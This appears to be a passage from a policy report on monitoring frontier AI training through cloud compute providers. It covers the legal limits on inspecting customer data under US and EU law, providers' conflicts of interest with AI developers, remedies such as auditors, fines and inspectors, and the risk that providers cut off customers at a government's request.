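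Supporters can reply that the limit does not affect small customers. A company that rents a few eight-chip servers uses far fewer than 758 H100s, and a provider already knows from its bills which customers come close. This answers the cost objection for direct customers, but it is less convincing for those customers' own clients, because a bill does not show whether a Singaporean software company is training a model for someone in China. The bureau could reduce the burden by stating how much inquiry is enough and whether operators must add up the use of unrelated customers.

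Nvidia argues more broadly that if the world's cloud companies switch to foreign chips, foreign companies will also build the models and applications that run on them, and the US government will lose influence over the computing it now hopes to control. This argument depends on whether Chinese customers and their providers can find good enough substitutes. Beijing banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres in 2025, so part of the shift would have happened without the November rule. But private Chinese companies kept renting American chips abroad, which suggests that many still preferred them to domestic ones.

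The Chinese government has objected too. Asked about Nvidia's reported condition, a foreign ministry spokeswoman called for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment" for companies from all countries. The more practical concern for safety is that rules based on nationality could make China less willing to join common rules for compute providers. The November rule would probably have to change before it could serve as one, since a Chinese company can't avoid the licence requirement by testing its models or opening its training records to inspectors.

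## What providers may inspect, and who checks the providers

Under the November export rule, foreign data centres may have to find out who owns their large customers and whom those customers serve. A safety law might also require providers to examine what their customers run. How closely a provider may look depends on its contracts, privacy law and, in the United States, the Constitution. Someone would also have to check the providers, because several have invested in, or compete with, the developers they would monitor.

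### Four kinds of data

Heim and colleagues sort a provider's information by how much it reveals about the customer's work. Billing records reveal the least. Readings from groups of machines (cluster telemetry) and from individual accelerators (chip telemetry) reveal more. The customer's own code and data, including model weights, are the most sensitive.

The table compares what providers' terms allow with what an American agency would probably need. Its last column is based mainly on *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a Stanford law student's article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. Courts have not yet settled most of these questions.

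| Data | What the provider may do with it | What a US agency would probably need to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Collect and use them routinely | A subpoena or a reporting law, but no warrant |
| Cluster telemetry | Use it to maintain and secure the service | The same |
| Chip telemetry | Some providers collect it; their terms should explain how they use it | Unsettled, because detailed readings can reveal what the customer is doing |
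| Code and data | Open them only to run the service or obey the law | A warrant in most cases |

Google Cloud's privacy notice of April 2026 classes payments, settings and performance measurements as Service Data, separate from the data that customers store or process. Google may use algorithms to find patterns in Service Data. It may also disclose this data if it believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to investigate a breach of its agreements or, within the law, to protect the public. A provider with such terms could probably run a workload classifier and report a suspicious result without changing its policy. But customers can sign an addendum that narrows how Google uses this data, and a large AI developer might insist on one.

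Google keeps most types of Service Data for up to 180 days, and payment records typically for at least five years. An investigator who arrived eight months after a training run might find the payment records but no telemetry. A law that relied on telemetry would have to set its own retention period.

Customers' files have much stronger protection. Under its June 2026 customer agreement, AWS may open them only to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. It must tell the customer about such an order unless that would be illegal. However, AWS can change the agreement by posting a new version on its website.

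Chip telemetry is harder to classify. Heim and colleagues count it as technical information about the machines, but warn that analysing some of it could expose details of the customer's data. They want providers to state clearly in their terms how they collect, store and use telemetry.

### When a provider acts for the state

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't stop a private company from looking through a customer's files, and police may then rely on what the company found. Lu asks when a provider that is legally required to monitor customers becomes an agent of the government, and so is bound by the amendment too.

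The Supreme Court has given no clear test for when a company that conducts a search is acting as the government's agent. Some federal appeals courts ask whether the government knew about the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. Others treat the company as an agent if the government compelled the search.

Most of the guidance comes from cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but does not require them to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google had not acted for the government when it chose to compare customers' files with known images. In another case, Facebook only had to state that it had a business reason for monitoring its platform.

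Lu applies the same distinction to compute. She thinks providers would have remained private parties under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, because it would have made them report foreign training runs they knew about but not search for any. A law that made them inspect training data would probably turn them into government agents, especially since no leading provider is publicly known to inspect it for its own purposes.

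Appeals courts disagree about whether officials go beyond a company's own search when they open a file that its software flagged but no employee opened. Two have held that they do, and two have disagreed. A workload classifier could cause the same dispute. If it flagged a job as undeclared training, an official who then opened the training data would learn far more than the provider knew.

A provider could reduce this risk by having its own staff review each flag, but it would need a business reason for the review. Under terms like AWS's, the staff would also have to work mostly from telemetry.

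### Usage records and encrypted files

Whether the provider is a government agent matters only if the customer has a privacy interest in the information, and customers probably have none in usage records. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that callers had no such interest in the numbers they dialled, because they had given those numbers to the telephone company. Lower courts have extended this "third-party doctrine" to internet addresses and to the sender and recipient of an email. Lu expects courts to treat compute purchases and usage logs the same way.

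She expects more protection for encrypted files. Many scholars compare encryption to a locked container, which police normally can't open without a warrant. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that it is more like writing in code or a foreign language, which the law had not historically protected. His critics reply that a good encryption key can't be guessed, unlike a language, which anyone can learn.

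More recent Supreme Court decisions favour the critics. In 2014 the Court required police to get a warrant before searching a mobile phone, even one seized during an arrest. In 2018 it declined to treat phone location records as information people had freely given away.

A provider might argue that customers agreed to a search when they accepted its terms. Courts are divided on this as well. In 2010 an appeals court decided that an internet company's right to access emails did not end its customers' expectation of privacy, but in 2020 a federal court in California accepted the argument for files on Microsoft's OneDrive. Lu found nothing in the terms of AWS, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud stating that they would monitor content for law enforcement. If a provider added such a clause, an AI developer's consent might carry more weight than an ordinary user's, because the developer's lawyers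 would have read it.

### The encryption dispute returns

Many cloud customers hold their own encryption keys. To inspect their files, a provider would have to build a backdoor, a deliberate way around its own security. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never made a final ruling on whether it could force Apple to help.

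Lu argues that a general order to build backdoors would violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Her argument has four steps:

1. Courts have accepted that some computer code is a form of speech.
2. A provider's encryption expresses its public commitment to privacy, as well as doing a technical job.
3. A law that forces the provider to undo the encryption makes it act against that commitment. Such a law is valid only if the government has a compelling reason and the law reaches no further than necessary.
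4. A backdoor into every customer's files reaches much too far, because few of those customers could be training a dangerous model. The ones who were could add encryption of their own.

The second step is the most doubtful. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and several scholars consider much encryption software functional. A decryption tool that only a few engineers see would communicate very little. The fourth step is stronger, and lawmakers would have good practical reasons to avoid a general backdoor even if it were constitutional. They could instead require the developer to prove specific facts about its work through confidential computing.

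The First Amendment also limits what the government can make providers report. Courts readily allow it to require commercial information that is factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome to supply. The date and size of a training run should pass this test. But the 2024 proposal would also have made providers report whether a model could aid cyberattacks, which is a matter of judgement, and Lu expects courts to examine that requirement more strictly. A law based on a compute threshold is therefore more likely to survive a court challenge than one based on dangerous capabilities, although compute is a poorer measure of danger.

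Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that lawmakers who draft AI rules carefully can avoid challenges under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law.

### How much privacy a large company can claim

Supporters of compute monitoring can answer most of these objections by not inspecting customers' files. They could ask only for the customer's name, the number of accelerators and the hours of use, and only for companies that rent thousands of accelerators. Providers already record all of this for billing. Phone records can reveal where a person sleeps and worships, but a record that a company rented 38,000 H100s for 90 days reveals nothing about anyone's private life. Lu accepts much of this, and recommends limiting both the information collected and the companies covered.

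The reply is less convincing when the readings are more detailed. In the MIT Supercloud experiments, software identified the type of neural network from chip telemetry with about 95% accuracy. A developer may regard its network design as a trade secret. A customer might compare such monitoring to *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house by measuring its heat from outside. But that decision relied mainly on the special protection the law gives homes, which data centres don't have.

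A low threshold would also undermine the reply. The strictest treaty proposal would regulate training runs that four H100s could finish in 90 days. Providers would then be reporting on university groups and small businesses. Even a large company's files can contain personal information, such as health or financial records in its training data, so searching them could affect many people who are not the provider's customers.

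### European rules on personal and company data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, not companies, so it mostly doesn't cover the total compute a company rented. But the provider's log of that usage may also contain an engineer's name and IP address, which the GDPR does protect. A regulator that needs only totals could have the provider remove these details before sharing the log.

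When a report includes personal data, the provider needs a legal ground for sending that data. Google Cloud's notice for European users lists two grounds that could apply, a legal obligation and Google's legitimate interest in preventing harm to others. Under the GDPR, the obligation must come from EU law or the law of a member state, so an American reporting rule would not be enough by itself. Users can object to processing that relies on legitimate interests.

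A customer has to rely mainly on its contract and on trade-secret law to protect information about its business. In a paper about its data-protection terms of September 2021, Microsoft said that it had never given EU business customers' data to any government except those of the EU, its member states, the United States and countries whose privacy laws the EU considers adequate.

The mention of the United States matters to Europeans because American law can apply to data stored abroad. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after American investigators had trouble obtaining data that US providers held in foreign data centres. American officials may therefore be able to obtain a customer's data even if it is stored in Europe. In 2024, European privacy groups were planning to challenge the latest transatlantic data agreement, after the EU's highest court had struck down the previous two.

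### Providers with a stake in the developer

In March 2024, almost all start-ups working on advanced AI had partnerships with large American compute providers, according to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank. The sums involved in these partnerships have since become enormous. The table shows the spending commitments in Anthropic's share prospectus, along with each provider's other interests.

| Provider | Anthropic's commitment | Other interest |
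|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | Invested in Anthropic; trains rival models |
| SpaceX | $120.5 billion | Trains rival models |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Invested in Anthropic; sells access to its models |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Has close financial ties to OpenAI, a rival |

These interests could bias a provider for or against a developer, and Google has reasons for both biases. A provider that depends on a developer's money has a reason to overlook violations. If an accurate report had even a 1% chance of ending Amazon's contract with Anthropic, Amazon's expected loss would be $1.1 billion in sales. A provider that trains rival models might instead report trivial problems to slow a competitor down, or use its telemetry to learn about the competitor's plans.

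Financial ties don't always keep a provider quiet. Amazon researchers reportedly alerted US officials to the flaw in Anthropic's Fable 5. But that flaw was in a finished model that outsiders could test. Few people outside the provider and the developer would see a hidden training run.

### Testing the remedies

An outside auditor could check a provider's reports against other companies' records, which is easiest when the provider and the developer are separate companies. But an auditor chosen and paid by the provider would have a conflict of interest too. A regulator could avoid this by assigning auditors and charging providers for the work.

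Licensing would let the regulator punish false reports. Heim and colleagues compare it to the licensing of companies that run critical infrastructure, and suggest that a provider that broke the rules could lose its licence or its access to the newest chips. These penalties would deter a small provider, but a regulator could hardly close AWS, because many businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI depend on it. Barring AWS from taking new frontier customers would be a more believable threat.

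Fines would have to be large. If hiding a violation saved Amazon an expected $1.1 billion and the regulator caught one false report in four, the fine would have to exceed $4.4 billion to make honesty pay. (The true figure would be lower, since Amazon's profit on the contract is smaller than its sales.)

Whistleblowers can reveal things that a provider's records don't show, as the Guardian's sources did about Unit 8200. An engineer who knew that a cluster declared for inference was training a model could warn a regulator, even if one company owned both the cluster and the model. Protecting whistleblowers by law costs little, but a regulator can't rely on them for routine checks, because someone has to know about the violation and be willing to risk reporting it.

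A company could also separate the staff who check workloads from those who sell compute or train models, and give the two groups different managers and bonuses. Heim and colleagues note that many industries restrict what the owner of a platform may do on it. Separating the staff would reduce everyday pressure on the checkers, though at Google they would still work for the same shareholders as the AI researchers. Competition authorities could go further by limiting investments between providers and developers. The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024. Strict limits would remove one source of bias, but some developers would lose funding they need to train models, and a provider could still depend on a developer as a customer.

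Government inspectors would have no sales to protect. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for the riskiest. Inspections would again raise the constitutional problem, but in a simpler form, since an official who reads a customer's files is plainly conducting a government search and would normally need a warrant. Counting chips and reading power meters should be much easier to justify.

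American law gives inspectors little power. According to Heim and colleagues, the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies to assess the country's industry, but doesn't set up continuing checks. Emergency economic powers apply only to foreign customers. Heim and colleagues propose a new authority inside the Commerce Department, where officials who manage AI risks could work with those who promote the industry. They think this would lead to balanced controls, but it could also make the authority reluctant to act against companies that the rest of the department is trying to help.

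### Cut-offs as a weapon

A government or a dominant provider could use these powers against rivals, critics or foreigners. Under its standard agreement, AWS may give a government a customer's files only if the law or a binding order requires it, but it may end the contract immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities". A government could therefore try to punish a company that criticized it by informally asking AWS to end the company's service. AWS could refuse, but the government might never have to defend the request in court.

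The customer would have little protection afterwards. When AWS ends a contract for its own convenience, it leaves the customer's files in place for 30 days, but it doesn't promise this when it ends a contract because of a government request. It also doesn't accept liability for lost profits or for the value of the files, which could include the weights of an AI developer's best model.

AWS can also end the contract without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice, which is a third of the length of a 90-day training run. A provider could therefore use such a term to hurt a competitor without inventing a safety violation. Developers that spend billions have probably negotiated better terms, though Anthropic's lease from SpaceX suggests that even they may get only a few months' notice.

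Providers have sometimes promised to stay neutral. In 2017 Microsoft proposed that large technology companies act as a "Digital Switzerland" and refuse to take any government's side in cyberattacks. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft helped defend Ukrainian government networks, and SpaceX gave the country free access to its Starlink satellites. Many people approved of both decisions, but Heim and colleagues cite them as evidence that voluntary promises of neutrality have limits.

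They propose formal rules on when a developer may use compute at a given scale, official channels between providers and regulators, a clear division of authority between government and industry, and an appeals process. Lawmakers could also bar providers from cutting off a customer at a government's request unless the request is in writing and cites a legal power. Publishing the number of such requests would help outsiders notice a pattern. Google already publishes figures on government requests for information, so a similar count for cut-offs should be feasible. Confidential computing would not prevent cut-offs, because a provider can switch off a machine without being able to read the data on it.

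### Whether customers are leaving

Distrust could drive customers away from American providers, but there is little sign so far that frontier developers are moving to national clouds. The five largest American owners of AI compute were still increasing their share of the world total at the end of 2025. That share measures who owns the chips, so it may not reflect moves by customers in other sectors who have shifted ordinary data to local providers.

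Individual cases also suggest that customers often replace one American provider with another. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its recordings from Microsoft to AWS, and Anthropic is reducing its dependence on rival suppliers partly by buying chips from other American companies.

Mistral had presented itself as a European champion, but CNAS noted that it too formed a partnership with a large American provider. It did so before Microsoft cut off Nayara and before the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold two models from foreigners. A European developer choosing a provider now might weigh the risk of being cut off differently.
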